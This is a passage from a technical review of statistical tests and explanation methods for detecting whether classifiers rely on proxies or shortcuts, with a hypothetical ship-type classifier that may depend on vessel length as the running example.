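Which variables to match on also depends on what the user counts as a legitimate sign of type. Tankers tend to be wider for their length than cargo ships. Matching on width removes that information from the test, so a user who considers width a legitimate sign should match on length and speed alone.

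A model that passes this test may still rely on a proxy that the analyst did not match. For example, a random forest could pass a test matched on length, width and speed by using bridge position, then misclassify a tanker with an unusual layout.

### Shuffling labels within size groups

Restricted permutation is an alternative to matching that doesn't discard any ships, but it tests the training procedure instead of one finished model. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) describes the method for confounders, variables such as ship length that are related to both the features and the label.

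The analyst sorts the ships into length bands and shuffles the type labels within each band. Long ships are still mostly cargo ships afterwards, but within a band, a ship's type no longer has any connection with the rest of its row. The analyst trains a new model on the shuffled labels, tests it on test ships shuffled in the same way, and repeats this many times. The resulting scores can be used to test two null hypotheses:

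- The algorithm learns nothing about type beyond what length reveals. The analyst rejects this if the score with real labels is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores.
- The algorithm does not learn length. The analyst rejects this if the shuffled scores are clearly better than guessing on average.

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) tried the method on classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking. The patients were older than the healthy volunteers, and age also changes how people walk. The classifiers had an AUC of just over 0.81 with the real labels and still reached about 0.7 with labels shuffled within six groups defined by age and sex, so age and sex could account for much of their success.

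A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, corrected part of this interpretation. The average shuffled score is a biased measure of how much the confounder contributes. They proved this for a linear model, which in ship terms has three quantities in standard units: the effect of length on some feature (a), the correlation between length and type (b), and the effect of type itself on the feature (c). Then:

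Contribution of length = a × b

Average after shuffling = a × b + c × b²

If a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, length contributes 0.18, but the shuffled data give 0.36. If length has no effect on the feature, the shuffled data still give 0.18.

The bias arises because the shuffled labels still resemble the real ones. Of the 500 long ships in the invented fleet, 90% are cargo ships, so a shuffled label matches the true one for 82% of them. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) makes the same objection. The first null hypothesis can still be tested, because the extra term disappears when c is zero. Rejecting the second is weaker evidence than it seemed, because the shuffled scores can be above chance even if length has no effect of its own on the features.

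Overall accuracy would not show that model B can recognise type. An algorithm trained on shuffled labels from the invented fleet would learn to use length and would score 90%, the same as model B with real labels. Averaging the accuracy of the four groups would distinguish the two, because the length rule scores 50% by that measure.

### The partial and full confounder tests

Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, tests a finished model without retraining it. His two tests need only the true label, the model's prediction and the confounder for each case. Applied to ships, with length as the confounder, they give these results for the invented fleet:

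| | Partial confounder test | Full confounder test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Among ships of the same type, the prediction is unrelated to length | Among ships of the same length, the prediction is unrelated to type |
| Model A | Reject | Do not reject |
| Model B | Do not reject | Reject |

The full test comes closest to measuring whether predictions follow ship type at a fixed size. The tests use only Model B's predictions, so its results are the same whether or not it uses the length column.

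For the partial test, the program first estimates how length varies with type. It then reassigns the lengths among the ships many times, favouring assignments that fit this pattern, so that a tanker usually gets a length plausible for a tanker. Each time, it measures how closely the predictions correspond to the reassigned lengths. The p-value is the share of reassignments in which the correspondence is at least as close as with the real lengths. The full test works the same way but reassigns the types.

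In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when the confounder explained only 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 cases, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time.

Spisak also tested models that diagnose autism from brain scans. Head movement in the scanner changes the images, and it was related to the diagnosis in these data. The original model failed the partial test. Spisak then tried a common remedy, predicting each feature from head movement and keeping only what was left over. Afterward, head movement explained 36% of the variation in the predictions, up from 11%, and the full test no longer found evidence that the model had learned anything about autism beyond head movement (p = 0.1).

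Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a similar failure in the Parkinson's data, where the same remedy did not stop a random forest from learning age. Correcting every column in a ship table for length could also fail, because a simple correction removes only simple relationships and a random forest can still use more complex ones.

These tests have to make some assumptions because, as Spisak explains, a theorem rules out any test of this kind that is both reliable and useful for every possible distribution. His tests assume nothing about the predictions, but they need a good estimate of how the confounder and the label are related. That estimate may be difficult to get for a type such as passenger ships, which includes small ferries and cruise ships. The tests also treat cases as independent, so an analyst should use one trip per ship.

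Most real classifiers would probably fail the partial test and pass the full one, because they use size as well as other information. With thousands of ships, even a very small dependence on length would be statistically significant. A rejection also does not prove that the model uses length as a shortcut. Large tankers might be easier to recognise than small ones for some other reason, which would make the predictions depend on length among tankers.

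### A test on the counterexample group

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a way to test models directly on misleading cases. They designed it for language models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, a word such as "never" appears more often in the second sentence when it contradicts the first, so a model can use the word as a shortcut.

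The test measures how often the model labels pairs as contradictions when they contain the cue but are not contradictions. It compares this rate with the rate for pairs that lack the cue. The null hypothesis is that the first rate is no higher than the second.

The same test works for a ship table if the cue is "long" and the label it suggests is "cargo". The analyst compares how often the model labels long and short fishing vessels as cargo:

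z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the rates for long and short fishing vessels, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of vessels, and p is the rate for both groups together. A z above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. Model A labels all 50 long fishing vessels as cargo and none of the 450 short ones. Model B labels 10% of each group as cargo, so its z is zero. A model that mislabelled 20% of the long vessels and 10% of the short ones would have a z of 2.1, so 50 counterexamples are enough to detect a doubling of the error rate. With only a few counterexamples, the formula is unreliable and an exact test is better.

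A significant result can occur even if the model doesn't use the cue. Long fishing vessels may also be faster than short ones and travel farther, and the model might be responding to speed or distance instead. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore added a second step. They had a language model rewrite each text to remove the cue without changing the correct label, then measured how the classifier's prediction changed.

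All ten selected cues passed the counterexample test in both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, but the second step, rewriting, confirmed only nine in BERT and six in RoBERTa. One cue failed this step in both classifiers, although it had the strongest association with its label. It may have failed for lack of examples, because it was rare and removing it changed the prediction by about 7 percentage points on average, much like some of the confirmed cues.

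Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on reviews, where the cues were words such as "excellent" and "stupid" and the label was whether the review was positive. The rewriting step confirmed none of them. They consider this correct, because such words are part of what makes a review positive or negative. The result follows partly from the method, since a rewrite that keeps the review's meaning has to express the same opinion in other words.

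One test is to change a cargo ship's length in the table, along with the columns calculated from it, and run the model again. The new length has to stay within the range of real cargo ships. If the prediction changes from cargo to fishing, it depends on size for that ship.

### Removing what other columns reveal about size

A model can depend on length without having a length column. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure this by changing the other columns until those columns can no longer be used to predict length. They then run the original model on the altered data, and the fall in accuracy is the indirect influence of length.

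The program alters each column by rank within each size group. Suppose the median top speed is 9 knots for short ships, 13 for medium ones and 16 for long ones. The program gives the median ship in every group the middle value, 13 knots. If the fastest tenth of each group starts at 12, 16 and 22 knots, the ships at that rank all get 16. The altered column still shows whether a ship is fast for its size, but no longer shows its size.

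Adler and colleagues tested this on 6,000 rows with three columns that contained the same information: a number, twice that number and its negative. A decision tree used only the first column and classified every row correctly. An ordinary shuffling method gave the other two columns no importance. When they removed any one column's information from the whole table, accuracy fell to about 50%.

Their method would therefore detect a vessel classifier that depended on length through perimeter and width, but it can also give a high score to a model that follows type. Suppose model B ignores length and uses a movement column that indicates the right type for 90% of ships in every group. That column indicates "cargo" for 82% of long ships and 18% of short ones, so it also contains information about length. Changing it to indicate "cargo" for half of each group would reduce the model's accuracy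 from 90% to 59%. This 31-point drop is length's indirect influence in model B, compared with 40 points in model A, even though model B is equally accurate at both lengths. When type and size are correlated, removing all information about size also removes much of the information about type.

The removal may also be incomplete. Adler and colleagues alter one column at a time, so a combination of columns might still reveal length. They also have to divide a continuous feature such as length into ranges, which leaves differences within each range.

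Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, avoid the ranges by training neural networks to separate each row into one feature and everything unrelated to it. One network compresses the row, a second rebuilds it from the compressed version and the feature, and a third is trained to predict the feature from the compressed version alone. Training continues until the third network can't predict the feature but the second can still rebuild the row. Marx and colleagues then calculate a SHAP value for the feature, using the rebuilt rows as input to the original model. With this method, changing a ship's length would also change its width and any other columns that depend on length.

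Marx and colleagues also report how well the separation worked, dividing the third network's average squared error by the variance of the feature. A result near 1 means the network could do no better than guess the average. A lower result means some information about the feature remains, so the influence score may be too low. In a test where a model added two numbers, a perfect separation gave the right influence to both numbers and all their proxies. A trained separation was less accurate and sometimes gave influence to a column of pure noise.

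### A definition of proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies inside the model. They were concerned with decisions about loans and jobs, where a proxy is a stand-in for something that the decision should not depend on, such as race. Under their definition, a program has proxy use of race if some step in its calculation meets two conditions:

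1. The result of the step is closely associated with race.
2. Changing the result of the step can change the program's output.

A bank that offers loans only in mostly white postal districts meets both conditions. If the districts it chooses have no overall association with race, it fails the first condition, even though an applicant's postal district may still reveal their race. The bank could try to hide its use of race by making offers to other people unlikely to accept them. Its offers might then show no association with race, but the program would still sort districts by race.

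Datta and colleagues measure both conditions on a scale from 0 to 1. For the result of a step X and a protected attribute Z, the association is:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The formula measures how well each variable predicts the other, and it is stricter than accuracy. In the invented fleet, length predicts type correctly for 90% of ships, but their association is only 0.36.

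A step's influence is the chance that the model's output changes when the step's result for one case is replaced with its result for another case chosen at random. The analyst sets a minimum for association and for influence, and a program searches the model for steps that exceed both.

For vessel classifiers, the attribute to avoid could be size, and the step could be a split such as "is the perimeter over 400 metres?". A search of this kind could find where a forest without a length column reconstructs length, but it would not show whether the model's predictions follow size. Model A and the version of model B that starts from length both contain the step "is the ship long?", with the same association with size (1) and the same influence (0.5), but only model B then corrects for the misleading cases.

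Datta and colleagues leave this kind of distinction to people, who decide whether each proxy use is acceptable. They also proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements, including that a model has no proxy use of an attribute unrelated to its inputs. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so it can give different results for two models with identical predictions.

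Forests are a difficult case for the search. Nielsen's tuned forest had 200 trees, each of which could split on length at a slightly different value. Any single split might have too little influence to reach the minimum, even if the splits together determined most predictions. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that many weak proxies can escape detection. If the search finds an unacceptable step, the program in their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), can alter the model to remove it.

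### Missing and misleading comparisons

Comparing ship types at a fixed size requires ships of both types at that size. There may be no 300-metre fishing vessels to compare with 300-metre cargo ships, and a statistical method can't make up for their absence. The analyst can report results for the lengths at which the two types overlap, but these results don't show how the model would classify a fishing vessel longer than any in the data.

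Where the types do overlap, matching ships within bands of a continuous proxy such as length still leaves some difference between them. If the cargo ships in a band from 150 to 200 metres average 170 metres and the tankers average 180, a model that uses length alone can still do better than guessing within the band. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found this effect in the Parkinson's data, where they detected much less confounding with two age groups than with four. A simple check is to run the proxy-only baseline on the matched ships. If it scores clearly above 50%, the matching is too loose.

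Proxies that nobody recorded are harder to control for. If most of the tankers in a dataset were heading for the same oil terminal, a model could recognise them by their course, and matching on size and speed would not reveal this. Matching on destination might, but crews often fill in that field poorly.

Wrong labels can also distort these tests, because mislabelled ships tend to end up in the counterexample group. If the crews of 1% of the 450 long cargo ships had entered "fishing" by mistake, four or five cargo ships would join the 50 genuine long fishing vessels. A model that correctly called them cargo would appear to be wrong, as with the two mislabelled ships that Yan and colleagues checked. If there were only five genuine long fishing vessels, nearly half the group would be mislabelled. The group is usually small enough for an analyst to look up every ship in a register before running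 the test.

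## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the data

Nobody knows exactly what rule a classifier trained on real ships has learned, so nobody can check whether its importance scores match it. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut in the training data, something that predicts the label but has no real connection with it, such as a stamp on every photograph of one category. They confirm that the trained model uses the shortcut, then test whether an explanation method, or a person reading its output, finds it. They also need a model without the shortcut, to check that the method doesn't report one in every model.

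### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained neural networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images from a single category. For example, when the task was to estimate age from hand X-rays, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

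To test whether a network used the tag, they added it to untagged images that the network had put in other categories and counted how many moved to the tagged category. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if over 85% moved, and as clean if under 10% moved for every shortcut and category.

They then tested four methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction, using only images that contained the tag. The table shows how closely each method's output resembled an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag. Identical images score 1, and two random images score close to 0.

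| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In the dog images, the methods highlighted the tag about as strongly for a network that did not use it as for one that did, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

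A user who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On these images, three of the methods produced explanations that had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 between the two kinds of network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown shortcut. Their scale counts these scores as weak similarity, so the explanations did differ, but a user with only one network has no second set of explanations to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, but it also relies on comparing models with and without the shortcut.

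Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | No warning, clean | No warning, shortcut | Warning, clean | Warning, shortcut |
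|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Even without a warning, two kinds of explanation lowered the median rating by a point, to 3, but that would not stop anyone from using the model.

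### Whether explanations credit the right features

Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier experiment that had planted backgrounds behind dogs and birds, and found that a network could do well using the animals alone. Their remedy is to scramble the labels first. For two categories, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new labels. Without the planted feature:

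Highest expected accuracy = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, a network that scores 95% must be relying almost entirely on the planted feature.

They trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue as the planted feature. About 70 of the networks passed 95% accuracy. A correct explanation of those networks would put nearly all the credit on the altered part of the image. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the credit on an altered area that covered 40% of the image. The methods also tended to credit a watermark's presence more than its absence, although its absence is just as good a clue to the other category.

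The result for text was worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% correctly, so it had to be relying on the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, even though many people treat attention weights as a guide to which words matter.

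Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any explanation method on a model that is certain to use a known feature. With a table of ships, an analyst could assign each trip a type at random, then replace the hull measurements of every "tanker" with those of a real long ship and those of every "cargo ship" with those of a short one. A random forest that scored well above 50% on new trips must be using the hull, and the analyst could then check whether the planned importance score ranked hull measurements first.

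### Features that cancel noise

A feature unrelated to the label can also receive importance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because a model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from a two-feature example by Haufe and colleagues (2014) that is easy to adapt to ships.

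AIS reports a ship's speed over the ground, which is its speed through the water plus the current behind it. Suppose that a ship's type, z, is 1 for a fast type and −1 for a slow one, that its speed through the water is z in suitable units, and that the current is η. The table has two columns:

x₁ = z + η (speed over the ground)

x₂ = η (current)

The current is the same for both types, so a model with only x₂ could do no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a model with weights of 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂ is always right.

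Shuffling the current, x₂, changes the model's output to z plus the difference between two unrelated currents. This raises the squared error by 2v, where v is the variance of the current. Shuffling the speed, x₁, raises it by 2 + 2v. When v is 4, the permutation importance is therefore 10 for speed and 8 for current. Marginal SHAP assigns the current a value of −x₂, which is large in magnitude for any ship in a strong current.

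Wilming and colleagues extend this to noise with a correlation of c between the two features and standard deviations of s₁ and s₂. The best linear model then has these weights:

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αc(s₁/s₂), where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

The suppressor's permutation importance is 2α²c²s₁², which is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or absent. LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP also assign importance to it. An earlier simulation, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had similar results.

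In one of their examples, the suppressor has a weight of 0.90 and the informative feature 0.42. Raw weights depend on each column's units, so this gap is less worrying than it looks. Under their formula for permutation importance, the informative feature always scores higher than the suppressor, by 2α. A suppressor could still outrank a third column that has a weak but real relation to the label.

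Some methods give the suppressor zero importance. The simplest computes the covariance between each column and the model's output. In the ship example, this is 1 for speed and 0 for current. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt this idea to explain single predictions by more complex models, and report fewer false attributions on a standard benchmark. But checking columns one at a time can miss useful features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which two features are each useless alone but informative together.

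Assigning importance to the current is an error only if the goal is to learn which columns are related to ship type. The model does use the current, so the explanation describes the model correctly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes this distinction between the truth about the data and the truth about the model.

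*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use a sensitive attribute only to remove its effect from other features. A vessel classifier might likewise use length to judge whether a speed is high for a ship of that size. Length would then get a high importance score even though the model used it only to adjust speed for size.

### Watermarks that mean nothing

In a famous example, an explanation method exposed a shortcut by highlighting a watermark in photographs of horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a highlight depends on what the network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark was no help in telling cats from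 dogs. The third had no watermarks.

The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group stayed at about 0.89 on both.

All five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether it had been informative or meaningless during training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detecting filter with no access to the network produced similar pictures.

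In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a network's predictions back to regions of particular training images. They report that this reveals shortcuts that ordinary highlighting misses.

This failure should be less severe for tabular data. An image network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it can hardly ignore one area completely. But a forest can ignore a column by never splitting on it, and marginal SHAP then gives that column a value of zero.

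### Laughter, wind and speech

Editing a photograph can leave traces that a natural shortcut would not have. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted shortcuts by choosing real recordings. For each of five sounds, they trained one classifier on clips that also contained a second sound and another on clips without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly better on test clips that contained the second sound.

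The detection method silences parts of a clip to find the tenth of it that most affects the prediction. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for concepts that recur across 30 clips. A concept counts if at least three of the six models produced it.

| Target | Second sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
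| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

Recall here is the average of recall for the target and recall for everything else. The classifiers learned four of the shortcuts, and the method identified three of them. The description "continuous sound" is too vague to identify the wind, though a person who listened to the clips might work it out.

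Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms in six classifiers, the five trained without the second sound and the one that didn't learn the clock. With only six classifiers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. They also counted only the planted sounds. For the clean applause classifier, the method produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and someone who didn't know the right answer might have investigated all three.

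It is also unclear whether the method detects what the classifier uses or just what the clips contain. All the applause clips in the first training set contained laughter, so a random tenth of each clip might have produced "laughter" too. The dog clips contained a ticking clock that the method didn't report, which is some evidence against this, but a clock may be harder to hear than a voice. Repeating the test with random segments would settle the question.

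### Shortcuts found in network traffic

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, worked with data closer to a table of ship records. Their classifiers identify the app or malware behind encrypted internet traffic, and each data packet has named fields such as address, port and time stamp. They looked for existing shortcuts in 19 public datasets rather than planting any.

They first scored how well each field alone predicts the label, using adjusted mutual information:

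AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I is the information that the field X and the label Y share, E[I] is the amount expected by chance, and H is the uncertainty about X or Y. A person then judged which of the highest-scoring fields predicted the label for no good reason. On six of the datasets, the researchers masked these fields and measured the accuracy of a neural network and a decision tree.

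Masking addresses and ports lowered accuracy for both models on all six datasets. On a ransomware dataset with ten categories, replacing the addresses and ports with random values cut the decision tree's accuracy from 38% to 26%. Wang and colleagues say masking the server name had the same effect, but their results don't support this. On one dataset, blanking the server name raised the network's accuracy from 96.2% to 97.8%.

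The study planted no shortcuts, so it can't measure how often its method detects them or raises false alarms. Masking a genuine signal would also lower accuracy, so a drop doesn't show that the masked field is a shortcut. The first step can also miss shortcuts. Wang and colleagues reason that a shortcut must be related to the label and so should rank near the top. But a weakly related field would rank near the bottom, and two fields may predict the label only in combination.

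In a table of ship data, length and width would probably rank near the top, and a person would still have to decide whether they are valid signs or shortcuts. Wang and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the purpose. A server name may be a valid sign of which app someone is using but a poor sign of malware, which can change the name to avoid detection.

### Tables with known answers

Recent experiments on tables have mostly planted noise or duplicate columns instead of shortcuts. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, made three kinds of artificial table with 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the label, and trained neural networks on them. This is the share of the credit that went to the useless columns:

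| How the label depends on the useful columns | SHAP | LIME | Katakam's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 16% | 17% | 7% |
| Curves and products | 41% | 62% | 24% |
| Mostly products | 50% | 63% | 40% |

An even split would give the useless columns 70% or 75% of the credit. Some of the credit SHAP gave these columns may be correct, even though the figures look bad for the method. On the two harder tables, the networks fitted their training data perfectly despite random errors in the labels. They could only have done this by memorising, and the useless columns would have helped them.

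*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this doubt by pairing each artificial table with a model built by hand, so the model's use of each column is known. But because the model is not trained, the test provides little evidence about what training produces.

*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) comes closer to the problem of overlapping hull measurements. It describes a random forest trained on water-quality data containing eight columns known to define the label and 20 noisy copies of those columns. The ranking of individual columns and copies was unstable. When the researchers added up the SHAP values for each column and its copies, temperature ranked first and dissolved solids second, and both kept their ranks when the researchers deleted the copies and retrained the model. Lower-ranked totals were less stable. Four of the eight columns together accounted for 0.3% of the total at first and roughly 15% to 20% in the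 analysis after retraining, which also used a different version of SHAP.

Only one of these experiments tested people on tabular data. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), online workers looked for a planted error in how a dataset handled missing values. Those who saw SHAP values, or the curves of a model that adds up one curve per column, did significantly better than those who saw LIME or only the predictions. This is encouraging for vessel classifiers because the way Yan and colleagues filled in missing speeds may have been a similar error.

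### From photographs to ship tables

Some shortcuts are easier to notice in a table than in an image. A user may never think of a blurred background as a shortcut, but an importance ranking lists length by name. Unknown shortcuts in a table are more likely to come from information the columns reveal indirectly, such as the identity of an individual ship.

Once noticed, length is harder to judge than a hospital tag, laughter or a watermark. Anyone who learns that a network uses one of those knows that something is wrong, but a high importance score for length seems reasonable because tankers and fishing boats differ in size. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study could fail by overlooking the tag, whereas an analyst with a ship classifier is more likely to see length at the top of the feature list and approve it.

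The confirmation step is also different for vessels. A network that changes its prediction when a tag is added has made a mistake, because the tag contains no information about the patient, but a vessel classifier may be right to change its prediction when the hull is longer.

An experiment on ships could copy the audio study's design. A researcher would choose two training sets from a large table of real cargo ships and tankers, one in which nearly all the tankers are longer than the cargo ships and one in which both types have the same mix of lengths. The researcher would train a model on each set, then test the first model on short tankers and long cargo ships to see whether it had learned to use length as a shortcut. Analysts would then see the importance scores for both models, without being told which was which, and the researcher would count how often they rejected the first model.

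The second model would be a hard test because a model needs length to make full use of the difference in hull proportions between tankers and cargo ships. Length could therefore rank near the top even though it had no relation to type in that training set, and an analyst who rejected the model because of that ranking would be raising a false alarm.

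## Performance on new ships and in new waters

Testing a classifier on new ships or in new waters can expose a proxy without anyone having to plant one. A trained model applies the same rule everywhere, but the link between the proxy and ship type can change from place to place. If a model uses length alone, its accuracy depends entirely on that link:

Accuracy of a length rule = 1 − share of ships whose length suggests the wrong type

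In the invented fleet of 1,000 ships, a tenth had misleading lengths, so model A scored 90%, the same as model B. In waters where 40% of ships had misleading lengths, model A would score 60% and model B would still score 90%. The two models would tie again in a second strait with the same mix of ships as the first. A new location is therefore a useful test only if the link between length and ship type is different there.

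Accuracy can also fall for other reasons. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, the new cases lie outside the range of the training data but follow the same pattern, as when a model trained on tankers under 200 metres is tested on longer ones. In correlation shift, a misleading correlation weakens or reverses, as when a model trained where nearly all long ships are cargo ships is tested where many are tankers. A fall in accuracy shows that the model used length as a shortcut only in the second case. Accuracy can also fall when the mix of ship types changes, because a model that is better at identifying cargo ships than tankers will score lower where tankers make up a larger share, even if its accuracy on each type is unchanged.

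Dimitriadis and colleagues tested only diversity shift, by holding out regions of 40 datasets as test data. Their model, which adds up smooth curves for single columns and pairs of columns, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, the program Meyer and Kleynhans used for ships. Smooth curves may help when a ship's length is missing from the training data, but they can't help when a length that was in the training data now corresponds to a different type of ship.

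### New recordings of familiar ships

A ship's type stays the same from trip to trip, so its identity is an almost perfect proxy for type within the training data. A model can pick up a ship's identity from its hull dimensions without seeing a name or MMSI, but that identity is useless for classifying ships outside the training data.

The best measurements of the problem come from a study of underwater sound. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, collected 2,460 hours of recordings of 4,218 vessels from two underwater microphones off Canada's Pacific coast, and took each ship's type from AIS. Researchers in this field usually cut recordings into short clips and divide them at random, which puts the same ships in the training and test sets. Hashemi and colleagues trained the same neural network on two older datasets and part of their own, first with a random split and then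 with each ship in only one set:

| Dataset | Ships | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, split by ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 265 | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 93 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip, five categories | 3,175 | 82.6% | 66.5% |

The random split raised accuracy on the two older datasets by 10 to 48 points across the two ways of turning the sound into images for the network.

The random-split score for VTUAD was misleading, but recognising individual ships probably does not explain the whole gap. The clips last one second, so a random split puts neighbouring seconds, with the same ship and background noise, in both the training and test sets. VTUAD also has only five tankers, so after a split by ship the network had to learn what tankers sound like from about four of them. That would be hard even for a network that ignored ship identity.

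Doubling the number of ships while keeping the hours of recordings constant raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, compared with about 1 point for doubling the hours with the same ships. This suggests that the number of ships in an AIS dataset matters more than the number of trips.

Splitting the data by MMSI can still leave the same ship, or one with identical dimensions, in both the training and test sets. A ship gets a new MMSI when it changes flag, and ships built to the same plan can have identical dimensions. Splitting by IMO number, which stays with a ship for life, solves the first problem. An analyst can reduce the second by keeping ships with identical dimensions in the same set.

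### Where a classifier succeeds

To see which ships their network got right, Hashemi and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the network had labelled each of 122,878 clips correctly. The second model used only details such as the ship's length, speed, draught and distance from the microphone, not the sound. The network labelled 61.7% of these clips correctly, so always guessing "right" would score 61.7%.

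| Inputs to the second model | Accuracy | Accuracy with ship averages separated |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 61.8% | 67.5% |
| Length | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Length and speed | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| All details except MMSI | 76.6% | 77.8% |

For the last column, they replaced each value with two values, the ship's average over all its clips and the clip's difference from that average. A ferry that averages 18 knots but passes at 12 would have the values 18 and −6. This separates the kind of ship from the conditions on the day, but it requires several clips of each ship.

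Adding the MMSI to all the other details raised the score to 80.2% when the training and test data shared ships, but on new ships the score was 62.3%, barely better than guessing. Without the MMSI, the model scored 76.6% on both familiar and new ships, so it was apparently not using length and draught to recognise individual ships. Because dimensions can identify a ship, comparing scores on familiar and new ships is a good way to check whether a model uses them that way.

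The researchers calculated SHAP values for the second model and concluded that length and size are usually the most important details for ship classification. But those values describe when the sound network succeeds and don't identify the sounds it uses. If the network relied only on propeller noise, and long ships had clearer propeller noise, length would still get a high SHAP value.

The direction of the effects suggests that the network may have used size as a proxy for vessel type. Greater length made a correct label more likely for cargo and passenger ships but less likely for tankers and tugs. A network that treated the sound of a large ship as a sign of cargo would make errors like these, and this network did confuse cargo ships and tankers more than other types. Testing it on cargo ships and tankers of the same length would show whether size was the reason.

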